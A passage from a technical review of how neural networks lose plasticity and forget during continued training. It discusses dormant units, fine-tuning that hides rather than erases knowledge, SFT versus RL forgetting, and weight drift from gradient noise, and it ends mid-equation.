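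Ordinary gradient training never ranks units or replaces them with newly initialized ones. Dohare and colleagues add a rule that does both, which they describe as a form of variation and selection among units. The rule kept plasticity high on the ImageNet tasks and eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100, where almost no units were dead at any point.

### Are silent units the cause?

Continual backpropagation also keeps the rank high, so its success does not show that reviving silent units restored learning. ReDo targets silent units more directly, but its results vary. In Robine and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, training with ReDo ended with 62.3% of units dormant, more than with ordinary training, and with lower accuracy. On the ImageNet tasks, ReDo removed most of the silent units, but many of the remaining units then fired on 75–95% of inputs, and accuracy stayed lower than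 with the other remedies.

Robine and colleagues tried controlling the firing rate directly by adding an offset to each unit's z. They raise the offset slightly when the unit fires too rarely and lower it slightly when it fires too often. The offset isn't trained by gradient descent, so it can change even when the unit is dead. On CIFAR-100, holding every unit near 50% gave better accuracy than retraining from scratch. This is good evidence that firing rates affect learning, although the method corrects always-on units as well as silent ones. On the ImageNet tasks, it improved a network that was already losing little plasticity by about one percentage point, so part of the benefit may not come from preventing that loss.

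Growing weights are no more reliable as an explanation. On CIFAR-100, Robine and colleagues found that the methods with the most dormant units ended with the smallest weights. They attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks the weights of dormant units with no gradient to counteract it. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that weight size, rank and the number of inactive units can each correlate with plasticity in either direction, depending on the learning problem. It points instead to changes in the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the weights. Where this surface curves sharply, the gradient changes so quickly that an ordinary step can overshoot. *FIRE* (2026) also treats increasing sharpness on new data as a main cause.

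Plasticity loss can have several causes at once. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), the share of dead units correlated at −0.51 with final accuracy, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and sharp curvature separately caused some failures. *SingularClip* (2026) lists another cause, outdated running averages in optimizers such as Adam, which can push weights in directions that suited an earlier task. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) finds that blocking one mechanism can still leave another that causes the loss.

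Abrupt task changes may also exaggerate the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually. But Dohare and colleagues still found a loss of plasticity in a small problem whose inputs changed one bit at a time.

### Silent units in language models

Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their units rarely output exactly zero on every input. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting their token tables. The models trained on eight languages in a repeating cycle, 5 billion tokens of one language at a time. After each cycle, the team trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how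 quickly the copy's loss fell.

All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones did so later. The fitted onset of this decline grows with model size to the power 0.83, so doubling the size delays it by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates well beyond the models tested. Onset marks only the point where improvement turns into decline, and the largest model had first become more than 1.5% better on the team's measure. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages.

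Dormancy does not explain these results well. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model were dormant, as were nearly 80% of the units in another layer of the 106-million-parameter model. Yet the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, and its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle. Dormancy scores are also relative to the layer's average activation, so a few very active units can make the rest count as dormant. If 95% of a layer's units are below 1% of its average, the other 5% produce over 99% of the total activation.

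An optimizer can leave units idle even when the task stays the same. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined Muon, an optimizer that treats a layer's recent average gradient as a matrix and gives all its independent directions equal strength. In many transformer layers, the matrix feeding the units has more rows (one per unit) than columns (one per input), so some units can still receive smaller updates than others.

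In a layer with four times as many units as inputs, an equal share would give each unit an update of length 0.5 before scaling by the learning rate. Dewulf and colleagues prove that the length of a unit's update is at most the length of its row in the average gradient matrix, divided by that matrix's smallest singular value (the strength of its weakest direction). If that ratio is 0.1, the unit gets at most a fifth of an equal share. It then learns and contributes little, which can keep its gradient small. Adam largely avoids this because it rescales each weight's gradient separately.

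In one set of training runs, a group of units received almost no updates from early on and never recovered. Equalizing updates across units left no such group and lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.591 to 2.561 in a model with 340 million parameters. Because the change affects all units, the rescued ones may not account for the whole gain.

Dewulf and colleagues also looked for dead units in two released models trained with Muon, counting units that had both very small updates and weak activations. Rnj-1, with 8.3 billion parameters, had about 5,630 such units out of 524,288, mostly in its early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the 8,192 units in the first layer met both criteria. Nearly all the same units met them on web pages, code and mathematics, so they probably don't specialize in one of these kinds of text. The researchers call this check preliminary, because a unit that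 has finished learning a stable feature can also have a small gradient.

### Whether a behaviour is lost with the unit

A unit that outputs zero on all the current data contributes nothing to the network's behaviour on those data. Sokar and colleagues confirmed this for their game-playing networks by removing dormant units during training, which did not reduce performance. But such a unit may have contributed earlier, or may still respond to inputs that the current data no longer contain.

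In the second case, silence can protect a behaviour. A ReLU unit that is silent on all the new data receives no gradient from it, so only weight decay and any leftover optimizer momentum can change the unit's weights. If the old inputs return and the earlier layers have not changed much, the unit can respond as before. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured dormancy on Vietnamese text, so some of the units they counted as dormant may have been active on the eight training languages.

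The ImageNet experiment does not show whether old abilities disappeared, because it tested each network only on its current pair of classes. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the network ended up classifying the classes introduced early at least as accurately as those introduced late, despite its many inactive units. The early classes had stayed in the training data, so the restoring gradient could maintain them through the units that were still active. The units that Dewulf and colleagues followed stopped learning early, so they probably never supported a mature behaviour.

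In the strongest case of a behaviour disappearing as units fall silent, Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk by reinforcement learning. With constant floor friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, but its weights had also grown and its rank had fallen, so the loss of walking cannot be attributed to the silent units alone. A more direct test would be to remove units while they are still active, record which behaviour gets worse, and check that behaviour again after the same units have fallen silent on their own.

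## Fine-tuning that hides a behaviour and fine-tuning that erases it

Fine-tuning can damage a behaviour even if every unit that supports it stays active, because training on the new data changes weights that the behaviour uses. For a single training step, the size of this interference can be calculated from the gradients.

### The damage from one step

Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on the old data and g_new the gradient on the new data. A plain gradient step on the new data changes the old loss by about

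−η (g_old · g_new)

The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the formula and shows that the remaining error is of order η². Training on the new data also improves the old behaviour if the inner product is positive, and makes it worse if the product is negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer and interference by the sign of this product.

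Suppose a network has two weights, its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. The old behaviour is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which the weights (1, 1) do exactly. The new data contain only the input (1, 0), with a target of 3, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | New output (target 3) | Old output (target 2) | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
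| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1 | 1.38 | 2.38 | 0.072 |
| End | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

At first the old behaviour is perfect, so the gradient of the old loss is zero and the formula predicts no rise in that loss. The first rise comes entirely from the η² term. By the second step the old gradient is (0.2, 0.2) and the new one is (−1.8, 0). Their inner product is −0.36, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.036, and the actual rise is 0.052.

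The weights (3, −1) would give the right answer to both inputs, but training on the new data alone cannot reach them, because the new input gives w₂ no gradient. That gradient would come from the old example, which is no longer in the training data.

Two tasks can share weights without damage. If the new input were (1, −1), every step would raise w₁ and lower w₂ by the same amount, and the old output would stay at 2. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) proves that removing the part of each update that lies along the old gradients leaves only damage of order η². *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that, with this method, the new task can no longer benefit from the old one and the network eventually runs out of free directions.

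### Catastrophic forgetting and what it leaves behind

Research on this problem goes back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989), who taught a small network the 17 sums that involve adding one and then the 17 that involve adding two. As French recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), accuracy on the first set dropped from 100% to 20% within five passes over the second set, and to zero after 15. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting.

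A network that gives wrong answers may still have the knowledge it was trained on. It outputs the answer with the highest score, so if the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest scores 4, adding 2 to the second score changes the output, even if the network's knowledge of that fact is intact. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. According to French, they often found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, but later studies found cases where relearning was not quick.

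Researchers now have several ways to look for surviving knowledge, the simplest of which is to change the prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed in 2024 that a different prompt can bring back capabilities a language model seems to have lost, according to Palit, Draye and colleagues in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026).

Probes can also reveal a hidden behaviour. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reports that a network's internal features often still separated the old classes after its output layer had failed. In networks that started from a pretrained model, the features lost almost none of this separation.

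Another test is whether reversing part of the weight change restores the behaviour. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined small networks from which researchers had tried to erase a concept. Fine-tuning on unrelated material brought the concept back, mostly by undoing part of the weight change from the attempted erasure.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used brief relearning to distinguish losing access to facts from losing the facts themselves. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they fine-tuned it on data about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

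To test what remained, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the old people and tested them on the other half. A model that had lost its facts would score near zero on the second half, because the retraining data did not contain those answers. Accuracy on that half was close to 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps of fine-tuning and 96% for those taken at the end. They call such losses spurious forgetting, and report a similar quick recovery of refusals in a chat model. Freezing the model's lowest layers raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that used no old data reached at most 22%.

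Fast relearning suggests that fine-tuning hid a behaviour, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that fine-tuning erased it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, the researchers who trained the bilingual model also fine-tuned networks on an artificial grammar with some of its rules deleted. The longer they fine-tuned, the longer the networks took to relearn the deleted rules, even though a probe could still decode those rules almost perfectly. The lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than an untrained network needed to learn them, because training first had to undo the suppression.

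### Recall that returns without old data

Palit and colleagues found a case in which training only on new facts first hides old facts and then brings them back. They used biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. Each attribute had between 127 and 221 possible values, which they split at random into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had values only from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had values only from the second.

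The researchers trained an eight-layer attention-only transformer on both groups together until it recalled every fact. They then fine-tuned it for 1,200 steps on 500 new people, without showing it any of the old ones. When the new people's values came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily.

When the new values instead came only from B's half, recall of B changed little, but recall of A fell to 12% by about step 50. It then partly recovered as the network learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. The same thing happened in a version with the usual non-attention layers, where recall of A fell to 53% at step 30, rose to 93% and ended at 75%.

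Weight decay cannot explain these changes, because with these settings it would shrink an idle weight by less than half a percent over the whole fine-tuning run. At the low point, the right value still ranked first among the values in A's half for 86% of the facts about A, so any values that outranked it came from the other half.

### A memory with overlapping keys

To explain the collapse and recovery, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, which maps a key (the person and attribute in question) to a value (the answer). The key of fact i is

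kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

All facts share the vector μ, while eᵢ is random and specific to one fact. In the transformer, μ corresponds to the wording shared by questions about the same attribute. One layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state. A normalization step then rescales every hidden state to the same length, and a second layer scores the possible answers.

In the first layer, each fact's gradient is its error vector δ multiplied by its key. The inner product of the gradients of an old fact a and a new fact b is therefore

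(δₐ · δ_b)(kₐ · k_b)

Two facts interfere strongly only if both their keys and their errors overlap. Here any two keys overlap by about α. The new facts' errors also point in the same direction at first, because the network spreads its predictions over both halves of the values while all the correct answers are in one half.

As a result, every old hidden state moves in the same direction, at a speed of α times the average error on the new facts. This shift raises the scores of all the answers in the new half, which hides the facts about A but hardly changes how they compare with one another. It mostly doesn't hide the facts about B, because it raises their answers too. If the new answers come from both halves, the shift no longer favors either half, and only gradual forgetting remains.

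Normalization explains the recovery. Suppose the part of a hidden state specific to one fact has length σ, and the shift, at right angles to it, has length s. Normalization scales the specific part by 1/√(σ² + s²), so with σ = 1, a shift of length 2 reduces it to 45% of its earlier size. At first this lowers the loss on the new facts, because the network gives confident wrong answers about the new people and the shift weakens the specific parts that produce them. Once the specific parts produce the right answers, weakening them raises the loss, so training reduces the shift.

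In the simplified equation that Palit and colleagues derive, the shift changes at the rate

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_shared − sγ_specific) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the length of the hidden-state vector in dimensions. The margin γ_shared measures how far the shared direction favours the right new answers over the network's current guesses, and γ_specific measures the same for the fact-specific parts. The shared margin soon drops to about zero, because the shift can move guesses into the right half but cannot pick the right answer there. The specific margin starts negative, which makes s grow, and later turns positive, which makes s shrink. Without normalization the second term disappears, and in the simulations recall of A then never recovered.

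The recovery comes late because the network learns individual facts slowly. The errors that the new facts share affect every hidden state with weight α, but a single fact's own error affects its hidden state with weight 1/N, where N is the number of new facts. With α = 0.5 and N = 128, as in the main simulations, the shared weight is 64 times as large.

Old facts also change individually, because the random part of each key overlaps slightly with the keys of particular new facts. Nothing in the equations reverses these small changes, so they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. When the memory got a fact about A wrong, it gave the answer for the most similar new key twice as often as the answer for a random new key.

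Preventing the collapse therefore does not prevent the slow loss. When the researchers removed the shared direction from every update, recall of A did not collapse, but it was 45% after 5,000 steps, compared with 51% in ordinary training. Adding 16 of the 128 old facts to the fine-tuning data raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

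### Removing the shift from trained models

Palit and colleagues then tested whether the common shift causes the collapse in the transformer. For each attribute, they averaged the change in A's answer scores since the start of fine-tuning and subtracted this average from the scores for every person in A. The average is the same for everyone, so it cannot supply any one person's answer. With the average subtracted, recall stayed almost perfect where it had collapsed before, leaving only the slow decline. Applying the average change alone produced a shallower collapse and a recovery.

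The timing also fits the explanation. Changing the learning rate and minibatch size moved the low point from step 34 to step 100, but each time the network had learned 36–44% of the new facts by that point. This range is not a general threshold, since the network had learned 89% at the low point when there were only 125 new people. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, which the equation does not explain.

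The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on new facts and tracked 422 facts it had learned in pretraining. The new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages in one set of runs, and about real products and their manufacturers in another. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

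The researchers split each weight matrix's total change into independent patterns and removed the strongest one (its top singular component), which made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. They did this instead of subtracting an average from the scores, which was impractical here because the old facts came with many different prompts.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
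|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Recall of the old facts was 87% before fine-tuning. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

The edit also lowers recall of the new facts, but it does more than return the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. The researchers tested this by comparing edited and unedited models with equal recall of the new facts. In the product runs, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%.

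Some of the old facts came back during ordinary fine-tuning when the new facts were about invented people, but none did when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared direction remains useful to the model and training does not reverse it. However, the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model. They expect recovery to be weaker on real data than in their deliberately extreme memory model.

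### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model produces itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better when both methods reach similar performance on the new task. They attribute this to how much training changes the model's output probabilities on that task, since reinforcement learning tends to change them less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning across several tasks and models.

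*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simple mathematical model. Even correct examples can have a particular style, and learning that style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. In the model, reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness avoids this source of interference.

In May 2026, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues compared the two methods' effects inside a model in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on science questions. To find the heads that mattered, they replaced their activations with those from an altered question and trained a mask to select the smallest set of heads whose replacement changed the answer to fit the altered question. They did this separately for the original model and each fine-tuned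 one.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the original circuit's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 265 | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 296 | 68% |

Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning adapted faster to the new task than reinforcement learning but caused more forgetting and changed the circuit more. The difference was small when performance on the science questions was low and grew as performance improved. In high-scoring runs, the overlap with the original circuit after two passes over the data was 59.0% for supervised fine-tuning and 72.5% for reinforcement learning.

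Some overlap would be expected by chance. The original circuit contains just over half of the model's attention heads, and a random set of 265 heads would include about 46% of that circuit, while a random set of 296 would include about 51%. The 52% overlap for supervised fine-tuning is barely above chance. Repeating the search on the original model would show how much of the mismatch comes from the search method.

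The circuit was the one for science questions, the new task, so a change in it cannot directly show that fine-tuning damaged the circuits behind older abilities such as common-sense reasoning. The analysis covered only attention heads in one model, and the paper gives no scores for the older abilities.

The order of training is unclear, which further complicates the comparison. According to the method description, reinforcement learning started from the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If so, the greater overlap means that some heads returned to the circuit, which would fit suppression better than erasure. But the plot of the two runs shows both starting from the full original circuit.

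Rojas Nunez and colleagues found a larger change in output probabilities after reinforcement learning, which they take as a sign that such changes do not reliably predict forgetting. But they measured the change on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

### Circuits for newly learned concepts

For *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (January 2026), Yao, Li and colleagues trained models on 3,075 facts about 1,000 concepts such as "dog", giving the concepts invented names so that the models could not already know them. They then trained the models on biographies of invented people and measured how far the scores of the right answers fell for 500 of the concepts. They ran the main experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has about 0.7 billion parameters, and repeated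 them on three models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

For each concept, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 70% of the model's performance on that concept's facts. Concepts with denser circuits, which have more connections relative to their number of components, tended to lose more in the second stage. The rank correlation between density and loss was 0.46 in GPT-2 Large and between 0.39 and 0.42 in the other models. Random circuits showed almost no correlation.

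Density does not necessarily make a concept fragile. Concepts with dense circuits may lose more because the model had learned more about them. Density correlated almost as strongly with how much the model had learned about a concept as with how much it later lost, and the concepts with the largest gains also had the largest losses.

Yao and colleagues also trained models on each concept together with 100 others. In GPT-2 Large, the average probability of the right answer was 57.5% when the others were the most similar concepts and 75.9% when they were the least similar. The circuits of similar concepts also overlapped more. This experiment measures interference during learning, not the loss of a concept already learned. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points. It grew when the researchers narrowed the comparison to the 20 most and least similar concepts,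 but it then mainly reflected slower learning.

They then used circuit density to choose which old facts to replay. They trained GPT-2 Large on recent real-world facts and then on the biographies. Without replay, the model got 1.9% of the recent facts right. Replaying 1% of them raised this to 11.8% when the facts were chosen at random and to 22.5% when they came from concepts with the densest circuits. The researchers did not test whether the facts the model still got wrong were suppressed or erased, and they tried this form of replay on only one model.

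### When fine-tuning hides and when it erases

Suppression is most likely when the new examples push all the old answers in the same direction. In the experiments by Palit and colleagues, this happened when the old and new questions were similar and the new answers came from a range that the old ones did not use. Performance on the old questions can then fall suddenly and steeply, especially at a high learning rate, even though most of the knowledge survives. Continued training on new data restores the old answers only if the change they share stops helping with that data. Otherwise, recovery requires another intervention, such as a different prompt, brief retraining or a change to the weights.

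Erasure becomes more likely when fine-tuning lasts long enough for many small, separate changes to build up. The risk is greater when the new facts use the same answers as the old ones. Recall of group B declined slowly when the new people shared its values, and in the associative memory, removing the common shift barely helped. The slow decline is only partial evidence of erasure, because a fact counts as lost as soon as another answer scores higher.

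Replaying old data reduces forgetting, but a small amount does not protect everything. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, although some remains because model capacity is limited. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, a small store of old examples kept the old classes distinct in the features, but protecting the outputs took a much larger one. The result for the associative memory was nearly the opposite, since replaying a few facts reduced the collapse but did little to prevent the slow loss of the others. The difference probably depends on what the old examples have in common. A few examples of a class can maintain features that the whole class uses, but replaying one person's birthplace cannot restore another's.

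## Slow drift from gradient noise

Fine-tuning can erase a representation even if the average gradient neither harms nor protects it. Minibatch noise pushes the weights in random directions, and this slow random movement is called drift. If the model uses the representation on the current data, the gradient repairs any damage from drift. Otherwise the damage accumulates, much as mutations do in genes that an organism no longer needs.

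Neuroscientists have observed a similar drift in the brain. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in the neural representation of a task without a change in performance. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, showed how minibatch noise can produce it in a network with two linear layers that learned to reproduce its input. Many combinations of weights solve this task equally well, because the second layer can undo any rotation of the activations between the layers. When noise moves the weights away from these solutions, the loss rises and the gradient pulls them back. The gradient doesn't correct noise that moves the weights from one solution to another, so the activations slowly rotate while the output stays the same. Activations drifted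 more slowly for inputs the network saw more often.

In this model, drift is harmless because both layers change together. An unused representation lacks this protection because its inputs never occur in training, so they produce no errors that would keep the later layers matched to its changing activations.

### How far random steps carry a weight

Under Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, largely regardless of the gradient's size. If all the steps go in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If each step's direction is random, most of the movement cancels. The average squared distance is then η²t, so the typical distance is η√t.

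The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for consistent steps and to 1/η² for random ones. For a distance of 0.01:

| Learning rate | Consistent steps | Random steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a tenfold lower learning rate, a consistent change takes ten times as long and a random one takes a hundred times as long. Adam averages recent gradients, so successive steps are not fully independent. At the usual settings this average covers only about ten steps, so it has little effect on the scaling over thousands of steps.

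Because Adam cancels the size of the gradient, drift continues at about the same pace after a network has learned its task.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues tested whether drift can erase what a transformer has learned, using text from an artificial grammar. Each sequence begins as one of 24 symbols. The grammar replaces this symbol with a pair, then replaces each symbol in that pair with another pair, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. In the main experiments, every symbol has six alternative pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols at the same level, so the researchers could work out which rules had produced any valid sequence.

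They pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol from the grammar and fine-tuned the network on sequences from the reduced grammar for up to 10 million steps. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules, and the baseline runs used no weight decay.

To measure the output, the researchers had the network generate sequences and counted how often these used a deleted rule. To measure the representations, they took a sequence that used only kept rules, replaced one pair with a deleted synonym and compared the network's activations for the two versions. The activations should be nearly identical if the network still treats the two pairs as synonyms. They also trained a probe to identify symbols from kept pairs and checked whether it worked on deleted pairs.

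The share of deleted rules in the output quickly fell from about half to nearly zero, starting with the rules closest to the tokens. With three rules kept per symbol, each higher level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a weaker initial gradient for the higher levels, but say their derivation is justified only for the lowest level.

The representations stayed almost unchanged for orders of magnitude longer. All the levels tested then began to deteriorate at similar times, although they had formed one after another during pretraining.

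With this late change, the network also lost the ability to interpret the deleted rules, long after it had stopped generating them. When given the first half of a sequence that contained deleted rules, the fine-tuned network at first usually generated a second half that fitted. Much later, it often generated one that did not fit. This almost never happened when the first half contained only kept rules.

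Relearning speed changed in a similar way. Between the two stages, the network relearned the deleted rules at the three higher levels faster than an untrained network learned them. After the representations had deteriorated, it relearned only the top-level rules faster. This comparison used a single random start.

### Two tests of the noise explanation

Luo and colleagues propose that the average gradient suppresses the deleted rules in the output, while accumulated noise destroys their representations. The scaling argument then predicts that the learning rate affects these two processes differently, which they tested at rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. The output curves coincided when the researchers multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate, while the representation curves coincided when they multiplied it by the square of the learning rate.

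The distance from the pretrained weights eventually grew roughly in proportion to √t, as in a random walk, rather than in proportion to t, as it would under a steady push. The η² scaling alone does not prove that the movement was random, because noise can also push weights systematically in one direction, and with plain SGD the average push per step is then proportional to η² too.

The second test removed most of the average push against the deleted rules. Ordinary training keeps lowering the probability of a token that no longer occurs, even when that probability is already tiny. The test dropped any wrong token from the loss once its score was more than 8 below the highest, or about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. The share of deleted rules in the output then stopped falling at a small value. The representations deteriorated just as before, so continued suppression was not the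 cause.

Larger minibatches would be a less informative test under Adam. They reduce gradient noise, but as long as noise dominates the gradient, Adam rescales the steps to about the same size.

### Weight decay and a pull towards the old weights

Weight decay can erase the representations before noise does. It moves idle weights most of the way to zero in about 1/(ηλ) steps. Luo and colleagues found that the representations disappeared on this timescale when it was shorter than the time drift needed. When it was longer, drift destroyed them first and decay made little difference.

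Lowering the learning rate tenfold makes decay ten times slower but drift a hundred times slower, so at low learning rates decay is more likely than drift to erase an unused representation first.

A pull towards the pretrained weights had the opposite effect. At every step, the researchers moved each weight a fraction ηλ of the way back to its pretrained value. If a weight takes random steps of size η, this pull holds it at a typical distance of

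√(η/(2λ))

With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is about 0.02, whereas free drift would move the weight about 0.3 in 10 million steps. In the experiments, a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run, while the weakest only delayed their loss. Neither the pull nor weight decay changed how quickly the deleted rules disappeared from the output, because their disappearance required only a small change in the weights.

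*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a related loss of trained behaviour in image classifiers. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input images. A faster version computes each change in a single step, but networks trained this way can suddenly lose their resistance to stronger attacks. In one run, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 minibatches, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

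Pan followed straight lines from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along these lines, while resistance fell by 69–77%, so training did little to restore the lost resistance. A modified method still collapsed in half of its runs on one dataset. Resetting the weights to their running average whenever resistance dropped prevented every collapse.

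Random noise cannot fully explain this case, however. With the original single-step method, Pan found that the weights kept moving in one direction and the average moved with them, so resetting did not help. The experiments show that a property can vanish when the training loss hardly depends on it, whether the weights move randomly or steadily in one direction. Constantly pulling the weights towards the average ruined training when the pull was moderately strong, because it also undid useful changes. The pull may not have harmed the grammar network because it had no new rules to learn during fine-tuning.

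### Natural language, code and realistic training lengths

In the English–French model, the internal change followed the loss of French output much sooner than in the grammar network, after only about 100 steps of fine-tuning. From about 1,000 steps onwards, the model relearned French almost as slowly as a model trained only on English, though still faster than an untrained one. Luo and colleagues also found that earlier French sentences were less help in predicting the next one once the representations had changed. By the end of fine-tuning, the benefit was close to that in the English-only model.

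The order of events was similar for English and Turkish, and in English–French models trained without weight decay. But the researchers ran each fine-tuning experiment only once and tested the noise explanation only on the grammar.

The learning-rate scaling gives a rough idea of whether noise could have acted so quickly. Because the squared distance is proportional to η²t, one can convert any run into the number of steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 that would produce the same random movement:

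| Training | Learning rate | Steps | Equivalent steps at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning run | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Bilingual model, start of internal change | 0.00006 | 100 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, full run | 0.00003 | 30,000 | 2,700 |
| Bilingual model, full run | 0.00006 | 100,000 | 36,000 |
| Grammar network, longest runs | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The models differ in how much movement they can tolerate, so these numbers are only a guide. Still, 36 steps' worth of noise left the grammar network's representations intact, so random drift is unlikely to explain the early change in French. The model probably still had much to learn from the English text, and the average gradient could have altered the weights that the two languages share.

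There is less evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code. They rewrote Python files to use a single style of indentation or a single way of inserting values into text, then looked for the same two stages of forgetting. They report a similar separation in "limited cases".

Fine-tuning runs of ordinary length can therefore suppress a behaviour rapidly, but the noise-driven erasure in the grammar network took far longer. Drift is more plausible when developers continue training for a very long time at a high learning rate on data that leave out an old behaviour. For example, a million steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 would produce as much random movement as 9 million at 0.0001.

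Representations can still change considerably in a short run. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) fine-tuned language models from different pretraining checkpoints for a fixed number of steps. At high learning rates, forgetting was worse when fine-tuning started from later checkpoints, where the loss surface curved more sharply. In SmolLM, both forgetting and the change in internal features grew once pretraining had begun to lower its learning rate. The study calls this change "feature drift", but the measurement covers all change in the features, including any caused by the average gradient rather than by noise.

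### Noise that draws units towards zero

Gradient noise can move weights more in some directions than in others. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can draw units towards zero even when the average gradient pushes them away.

A unit whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero outputs zero, as long as its activation function maps zero to zero. The gradients for its incoming weights and bias are multiplied by its outgoing weights, and the gradients for its outgoing weights are multiplied by its output. All of these gradients are therefore zero on every minibatch, and the unit stays at zero. Two units with identical weights also stay identical, because they always receive the same gradients.

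Close to zero, the average push and the noise both shrink in proportion to the unit's size x. In one dimension, a simplified equation for this is

dx = μx dt + ζx dB

where μ is the average growth rate, ζ (the volatility) is the strength of the noise, and dB is a small random change. The logarithm of x then changes at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2, so x typically shrinks if μ is less than ζ²/2.

With a growth rate of 0.01 and a volatility of 0.2, the net rate is

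0.01 − 0.2²/2 = −0.01

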